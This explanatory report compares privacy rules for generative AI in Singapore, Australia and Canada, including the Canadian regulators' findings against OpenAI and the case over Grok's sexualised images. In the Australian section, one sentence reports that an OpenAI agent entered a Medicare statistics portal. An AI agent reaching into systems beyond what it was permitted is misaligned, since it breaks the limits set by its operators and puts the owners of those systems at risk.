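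Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act normally requires a company to tell people why it wants to use their information and to get their consent. The business improvement exception lets a company use information without consent to improve or develop its products, services or processes, or to understand its customers. The research exception covers research with a clear public benefit, and the company cannot use the results to make decisions about the people concerned. Both exceptions apply only if the company cannot reasonably achieve its purpose without information that identifies people.

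Companies can rely on these exceptions to train, test and monitor AI, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions. When they use the finished system to make recommendations or decisions about people, the normal rules on notice and consent apply. A company that buys the system from a service provider is still primarily responsible for complying with the Act, although the provider should help, according to the National Law Review.

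### When developers may scrape the web

The PDPC published separate guidelines on generative AI on 20 July 2026, after a consultation from 2 June to 1 July. Forty organisations responded, including Google, Meta and the Singaporean bank DBS, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore spells out how personal data can be used in GenAI* (2026). The guidelines are advisory, but the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia expects them to play a key role in assessing whether a company broke the Act (*Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, 2026).

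Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act lets organisations collect, use and disclose publicly available personal information without consent. The Personal Data Protection Commission confirmed that this exception covers web scraping to develop a generative AI model. A developer can scrape any page that anyone can open without restriction, as long as a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

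Singapore's exception for public data is more permissive than Japan's current rule, which requires consent for sensitive information even when it is public. Singapore's Act has no separate category of sensitive information, as Koek and Curatella (2026) note in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026*, so the same exception covers a public post about someone's illness and a public post about their job. Only the reasonableness test could lead to a different result.

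Many websites restrict access with what the PDPC calls "digital barriers", such as paywalls, registration forms, passwords and tools that block bots. Information behind a barrier may still count as publicly available. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), a developer should consider:

- the purpose of the barrier, such as making money from the content
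- whether the public at large can still get in, or only a particular group
- how many steps access takes and how complicated they are
- whether the same information is available elsewhere without restriction

According to Drew Network Asia's *PDPC update* (2026), the PDPC's draft gave three examples of information that remains public: official registers that anyone can search for a fee, news sites that offer a few free articles before charging, and large forums that anyone can join by registering. By the same reasoning, a patients' forum whose moderators admit only people with a particular illness would probably not be public.

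If it is reasonably arguable that the information is not public, a developer that scrapes it must explain its reasoning in writing and show the PDPC this record on request. The draft instead recommended, as best practice, that developers notify a website before scraping personal information behind its barrier, according to DSCI's *Brief* (2026). The website could then allow access, strengthen the barrier or take an unresolved dispute to the PDPC.

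The Association for Competitive Technology, which represents small software developers, objected that contacting every source would be too burdensome and proposed that developers could instead respect machine-readable signals on websites (ACT, 2026). The law firms' summaries of the final guidelines mention the written record but not the notice to websites, so the PDPC may have dropped that recommendation. After the consultation, the PDPC added illustrations and more examples of barriers. Rajah & Tann's list of barriers in the final version includes restrictions based on location or eligibility, which are not in Drew's list for the draft.

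The PDPC advises people and organisations to set up barriers if they do not want others to scrape the personal information they put online. This advice helps a forum's operator more than the people who post or are discussed there, because only the operator can change how the site works. The exception applies only to privacy law, so a developer that scrapes lawfully under the Act may still breach a website's terms of use or another law.

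### Notice before training on users' information

The rules are stricter for information that people give a company or generate by using its services. Before training a model on it, the company should check whether an exception, such as the one for business improvement, applies. If none does, it needs consent. For large-scale training or fine-tuning, the company must say explicitly that it will use the information to develop AI, because a general reference to "new product development" is not enough.

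According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the PDPC encourages companies to describe what the model does, what types of information they will use to train it, how they will use that information, and how people can refuse or withdraw consent. Companies can put this in a privacy policy, in the terms of service or in the product itself. Drew described these details as a minimum under the draft. In the final version, the PDPC asks for them as far as practicable, and it told respondents that it does not require a fixed template.

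At the launch, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave the example of a customer-service team that wants to fine-tune a model on recorded calls containing names, addresses and billing details. If the company needs consent, it must tell customers plainly that it wants to use their calls to develop AI. It cannot refuse to serve customers who say no, unless using their information this way is reasonably necessary to provide the service. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) explains that a company that already has a customer's consent needs fresh consent if AI training departs materially from the original purpose and a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate.

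The business improvement exception could make much of this unnecessary, because the special notice is required only when a company relies on consent, as Baker McKenzie points out. Better customer service seems to qualify as a business improvement, but the company would have to show that it needed information that identifies people. A model can probably learn to handle a billing complaint without the caller's name and address. If the company removes enough detail to anonymise the recordings, the Act no longer applies to them. How often customers receive a notice will therefore depend largely on how strictly the PDPC interprets the exception.

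The PDPC also asked in the consultation whether companies should give AI-specific notices in other situations. ACT argued that a separate notice at every interaction would tire people and make them pay less attention. The PDPC still considers the notices most critical for training and fine-tuning, but supports companies that choose to give them for other uses.

### Who is responsible for a generative AI system

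The PDPC divides responsibilities between three roles. If the retailer with the chatbot were in Singapore, they would look like this:

| Role | In the chatbot example | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that developed the language model | Follow the whole Act when using personal information to develop models, including users' prompts. Review regularly whether it still needs the training data it keeps. |
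| System provider | The vendor that built the chatbot | Follow the whole Act for personal information in its own datasets. When processing information for the retailer, keep it secure and review whether new products need more protection. |
| System deployer | The retailer | Take primary responsibility for whether the chatbot can meet the Act's requirements. Define what it is for, and protect the information that passes through it. |

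A model or system provider has fewer duties when it only processes information on a client's behalf, as a "data intermediary". For example, a model provider is a data intermediary if it uses a retailer's customer conversations only to generate answers. If it also collects the conversations to develop its own models, it must comply with the whole Act. After the consultation, the PDPC clarified that one company can have several roles and needs policies for each.

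The retailer has to protect prompts and answers as well as its original customer records. In the draft, the PDPC also told deployers to explain to users what kinds of information to enter. It expects deployers to review their safeguards regularly, especially for AI agents.

ACT supported the three roles but said a small deployer can meet its responsibilities only if companies further up the supply chain give it enough information. It asked for providers to give deployers a short document on matters such as training data, retention and measured rates of data leakage. The PDPC encourages providers to share information about their safeguards and tells deployers to make sure they have enough of it before they buy. A small retailer may struggle to get details from a large model provider that has no duty to supply them.

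On the same day, another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, introduced voluntary "info cards" for chatbots. The cards, which are similar to the labels on food and medicine, explain in plain language what a chatbot is for, how it handles users' information and how to report a problem.

### Requests to see or correct information

People in Singapore can ask an organisation to give them access to their personal information or correct it, even after the organisation has used it to develop generative AI. The organisation must comply unless an exception applies. It can refuse access if the burden of providing it would be unreasonable or out of proportion to the person's interests, and refuse a correction if it has reasonable grounds.

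Both kinds of request are difficult for AI developers. A training dataset may be too large to search easily for one person's data, and developers have no reliable way to remove a single fact from a finished model. The PDPC acknowledges these difficulties but does not exempt developers from responding.

Singapore's PDPC expects companies to handle requests about personal information differently depending on where the information is held. If a chatbot looks up customer records in a database, the company can usually find and correct an entry, so the PDPC gives this as an example of a request the company should grant. For training datasets, the PDPC encourages companies to remove the information, including anything inaccurate, before they next train a model. It also recommends checking accuracy when collecting information and recording where training data came from.

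When a model has already learned something inaccurate, the PDPC asks companies to follow progress in removal techniques and adopt suitable ones over time. The software industry group BSA had asked the PDPC to consider technical feasibility and not prescribe particular methods (*Singapore*, 2026). ACT wanted the PDPC to accept corrections to a model's output where retraining would be impossible or too expensive. The final guidelines suggest output filters as an interim measure.

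A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating a false statement about someone, but the model may still contain it. The statement could reappear if a user words a question in a way the filter does not catch, or if another company uses the same model without the filter.

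## Australia and Canada on training models with public web data

Australian law has no exception as broad as Singapore's for publicly available information. A developer that scrapes an open web page collects the personal information on it and must follow rules on fairness, consent and notice. In their investigation of OpenAI, Canadian regulators also rejected the idea that developers are free to use anything visible online. But they applied four different laws and disagreed about whether better safeguards could make scraping lawful.

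### Australia's guidance for developers

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the Privacy Act 1988, published guidance on 21 October 2024 for organisations that build a generative AI model or fine-tune someone else's. The Act covers government agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million, some smaller ones such as health service providers, and foreign companies that do business in Australia.

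Stephanie Otorepec, a director at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), pointed out that Australia's Privacy Act does not let companies process personal information on the basis of legitimate interests or business improvement. Developers therefore have to justify scraping under the Act's ordinary rules on collection.

Those rules require an organisation to collect only what it reasonably needs, by lawful and fair means, and directly from the person unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. The OAIC considers it generally unfair to collect information covertly. Scraping is generally covert, because people rarely know that a developer is copying their posts or photographs. Whether it is also unfair depends on factors such as:

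- what the person would reasonably expect
- how sensitive the information is
- what the developer wants it for, including how the model will work
- the risk of harm
- whether the person chose to make the information public, or someone else posted it
- what the developer does to protect privacy, such as deleting information or giving people control over its use

A food writer's signed recipes would probably pass this test, while a post about a neighbour's drinking would do badly on almost every factor. A scraper collects both in the same way. The OAIC suggests excluding whole sources, such as public social media profiles, and filtering out personal information before training. A developer that plans to remove names later must still follow the rules, because it has already collected the information.

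If developers cannot notify people individually, the OAIC asks them to consider publishing an accessible explanation that lists the categories of information, the kinds of websites it came from and, if possible, their addresses. It recommends leaving a reasonable time between this notice and training. Even so, the notice will mostly reach people who already suspect that a developer has their information.

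These duties also apply to a developer that uses a ready-made dataset. A developer that downloads pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, is collecting personal information and has to consider how the archive obtained it.

### Photographs and other sensitive information

The Act generally requires consent to collect sensitive information. If a developer has no consent and no exception applies, it must delete the information. The OAIC says developers cannot infer consent from a website's failure to block scraping.

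In the OAIC's example, a developer scrapes public profile pictures from a social media site. The pictures are clear enough to recognise people and infer their race or medical conditions. The developer needs consent unless an exception applies.

Taken literally, this would rule out scraping most clear photographs of faces, since viewers can often guess a person's race. Elsewhere the OAIC uses a narrower test, treating a picture as sensitive if it "clearly implies" such a characteristic. The guidance does not settle which test applies, which matters a great deal to developers of image generators.

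### Information a company already holds

Unless another exception applies, a company that trains a model on its customers' information without their consent must show that they would reasonably expect this secondary use and that the use is related to the original purpose, or directly related if the information is sensitive. Customers' expectations when the company collected the information matter most, so changing the privacy policy later is generally not enough.

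The OAIC gives the example of a social media company that has collected posts since 2010 to run its service. In 2024, the company updates its privacy policy, then trains a language model on the old posts so that it can license the model to others. The Act would not permit this, because users could not have expected it and the training is too weakly linked to the original purpose. But a chatbot company could probably train future versions on users' prompts if a sentence above the input box told them so from the start.

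A bank that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on old customer queries falls between these cases. The OAIC says the bank should first remove personal information if it can. If it can't, it should tell current and former customers what it plans to do and let them opt out. Relying on an opt-out is hard to reconcile with the OAIC's view that silence is generally not consent. The opt-out may help show that customers could expect the new use, but it gives little protection to a former customer who never sees the message.

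### Accuracy and the use of finished systems

The Act also requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and false statements that a model generates about a real person count as personal information. How much a developer must do depends on what the system is for, with riskier uses calling for more testing and stronger safeguards. The OAIC sees less risk in a song generator than in a system that summarises insurance claims for assessors. Output intended only as a probable guess does not need to be perfectly accurate, but the developer must explain that limit clearly.

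The OAIC published a companion guide that advises deployers of commercially available AI products, as best practice, not to enter personal information into publicly available generative AI tools.

### What the OAIC has done since

In 2025 the OAIC examined the use of patients' scans from the radiology company I-MED to train medical AI. It closed the inquiry because the data were sufficiently de-identified. The decision gives health companies a way to supply training data without consent, but it will be less useful to developers who scrape the web, where names and personal stories are mixed into ordinary text. Otorepec had warned in 2024 that it was becoming easier to re-identify people from de-identified data.

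In September 2026 the OAIC published resources on automated decisions. A 2024 amendment due to start on 10 December 2026 will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported that the agent had not accessed personal information. If that is right, the Privacy Act may have little bearing on the incident. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) does not appear to have announced any action over it.

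### Canada's investigation of OpenAI

On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings against OpenAI. Their three-year investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI retired these models in July 2024 and April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

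OpenAI did not let the investigators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns. They relied on their own tests of ChatGPT, OpenAI's written answers and interviews with its employees, according to the full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026).

More than 99% of the pre-training data came from the public web. OpenAI removed pirated, duplicate and harmful material, and for GPT-4 it also removed some sites that compile information about individuals. It kept social media and did not screen out websites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the training data must have included information about children and about people's illnesses, political beliefs and opinions about others. OpenAI called its collection of personal information "incidental". The regulators disagreed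 because of the amount involved, although they accepted that OpenAI was not specifically looking for it.

OpenAI also disputed the regulators' jurisdiction over its work before ChatGPT became available in Canada in November 2022. The regulators answered that OpenAI had already used Canadians' information to develop ChatGPT and was still using the datasets.

### Whether OpenAI collected too much

The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information from the web and licensed datasets than it needed. They had no such objection to OpenAI training on people's chats, because it used only a small share of them, separated them from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details.

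OpenAI argued that nobody could build a capable general-purpose model in a less intrusive way. It cited a Google experiment from September 2025, in which a model trained with a mathematical technique for protecting privacy was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The regulators pointed to a filter that OpenAI had recently developed to mask names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. In their view, this showed that OpenAI could have trained the earlier models less intrusively at a comparable cost. The filter does not quite show this, because it may not have been feasible before ChatGPT's launch. The regulators' criticism that OpenAI had excluded too few categories of website is stronger, because excluding more would not have required new technology.

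### Whether people had consented

OpenAI said it had people's implied consent to train on public web pages. It argued that the technology was highly beneficial, that the company could not identify and notify everyone in the data, and that people expect less privacy for what they post openly. It cited a 2025 Alberta court decision about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The court said that people who post without using privacy settings expect search engines to index what they post.

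Canada's federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected the comparison with search engines. They reasoned that when OpenAI collected the data, people knew about search engines, but hardly anyone expected a chatbot company to train on their posts. Some of the material was decades old, and some was what other people had written about them. An opt-out did not help people who were unaware of the training. The regulators also said that companies generally need express consent for sensitive information.

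These three laws have a narrow exception for publicly available information. In British Columbia, for example, it covers sources such as directories, registries and publications, but not social media. OpenAI argued only that the exception might cover some licensed datasets, such as news archives. Clearview's court cases could change the exception's scope, but the regulators did not expect them to make most of OpenAI's training data exempt.

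### Four laws and three outcomes

All four regulators found the complaint "well-founded", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law. They differed on whether the company's new measures were enough, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. A regulator that called the complaint "conditionally resolved" was satisfied as long as OpenAI kept its commitments.

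| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Unresolved, because OpenAI lacked valid consent for scraped data |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy |

The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI may now rely on implied consent to train on public web pages, because the new filter and other safeguards reduce the risk and people are now more likely to expect this kind of training. The commissioner acknowledged that the data would still contain some private individuals' information, including old posts and posts by other people.

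This reasoning lets OpenAI benefit from a change in expectations that its own product helped to cause. People can also know that companies scrape the web without agreeing to it. The evidence for the filter came from OpenAI, which reported that the filter found 98–99% of the personal information in a public set of artificial test texts, after OpenAI had fine-tuned it on a small part of that set. Real web pages may be harder to filter, and even a 1% failure rate across trillions of words could leave a lot of personal information.

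The laws of British Columbia and Alberta left less room for interpretation. They let a company assume consent if people voluntarily gave it their information for the purpose in question, or if it notified them and they did not object within a reasonable time. OpenAI met neither condition. *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, adds that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data under either law.

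Both regulators declined to rule on later models. But the same conditions apply to any scraped personal information, and neither a filter nor greater public awareness meets them. If OpenAI still collects such information in these provinces without another legal basis, its current models probably have the same problem.

Quebec's regulator accepted that people who publish information online may sometimes have agreed to its reuse, depending on what the website told them. But OpenAI had not documented that they had agreed. The regulator said OpenAI should check whether people knew that others could use their information to train AI, and whether someone else had posted it without their permission. OpenAI could hardly check this for every page it scrapes.

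OpenAI also claimed a Quebec exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material that informs the public. The regulator agreed that the exception could cover datasets from news publishers, but not everything on the web. It did not consider ChatGPT's answers journalism, because the model predicts likely words without editorial judgement.

The regulators said that only legislators could change these laws to suit AI. Japan's legislators have since done so with an exemption from consent requirements. Canada's federal commissioner said in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* that current laws apply to AI but updated ones would help.

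### Training on users' chats

OpenAI gave new users a single notice that it might review their chats and train on them. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found this insufficient and said OpenAI should have obtained express consent. Until April 2024, people who opted out in their account settings also lost their chat history. The federal commissioner now accepts implied consent for chats as well, for much the same reasons as for web data.

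Quebec's regulator thought the notice was adequate for people with an account or the app. People who used the website without an account saw it only after sending their first prompt, which was too late.

Quebec also has a stricter rule on privacy settings. Since 22 September 2023, technology services that offer them must use the most private option by default. OpenAI argued that this applied only to sharing information with outsiders, but the regulator found that it also covered training. ChatGPT should therefore have left chats out of training unless users chose to include them. Changing the default could have a large effect, because OpenAI reported that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023.

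### The remaining findings

Canada's federal, British Columbia and Alberta privacy regulators found that OpenAI had breached their rules on openness and accuracy. OpenAI's explanations of its training data did not make clear that it might use posts from blogs, forums and social media. It had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as history and mathematics, but not on personal information. Its warnings about errors were not prominent enough, and users often had no sources to check.

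All four regulators found problems with access, correction and deletion. OpenAI would show people their information in the training data only if it could verify that the information was uniquely theirs. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared. OpenAI could not remove a person from a trained model, so it answered deletion requests by blocking verified details from ChatGPT's answers and filtering them out of future training. People it could not match to the data did not get this protection.

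The regulators also held that OpenAI breached its duty of accountability by launching ChatGPT without a final policy on how long to keep personal information, and without knowing how accurate the product was about people.

### What OpenAI agreed to do

OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the laws in most respects, but made several commitments. It would publish a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices alongside the findings. By early August 2026 it would show people without an account the notice about training before their first prompt, and explain its data sources more fully. By early November it would:

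- make the copies of personal information that users can download easier to read
- confirm that it has controls to keep retired datasets out of active model development
- test a safeguard to stop ChatGPT revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' children and other relatives who are minors

OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met its commitments, none of which requires it to stop scraping or to retrain its current models. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations, but the provincial regulators can issue orders. Quebec's regulator said it would consider issuing one after monitoring OpenAI's progress.

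### Grok and sexualised images

On 11 June 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner published findings on X and its sister company xAI about what xAI's chatbot, Grok, did with people's photographs. In December 2025, users began using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) cites an outside estimate of 3 million such images in 11 days.

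The companies said users were responsible. The commissioner found that the companies needed the consent of the people shown and had released the tool without adequate safeguards. X had carried out a privacy impact assessment for an earlier image model but did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after launch.

The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual independent audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports. The commissioner could not order a suspension or impose a fine, and left the case unresolved. Earlier, in February 2026, 61 privacy authorities had issued a joint statement on AI-generated imagery and privacy.
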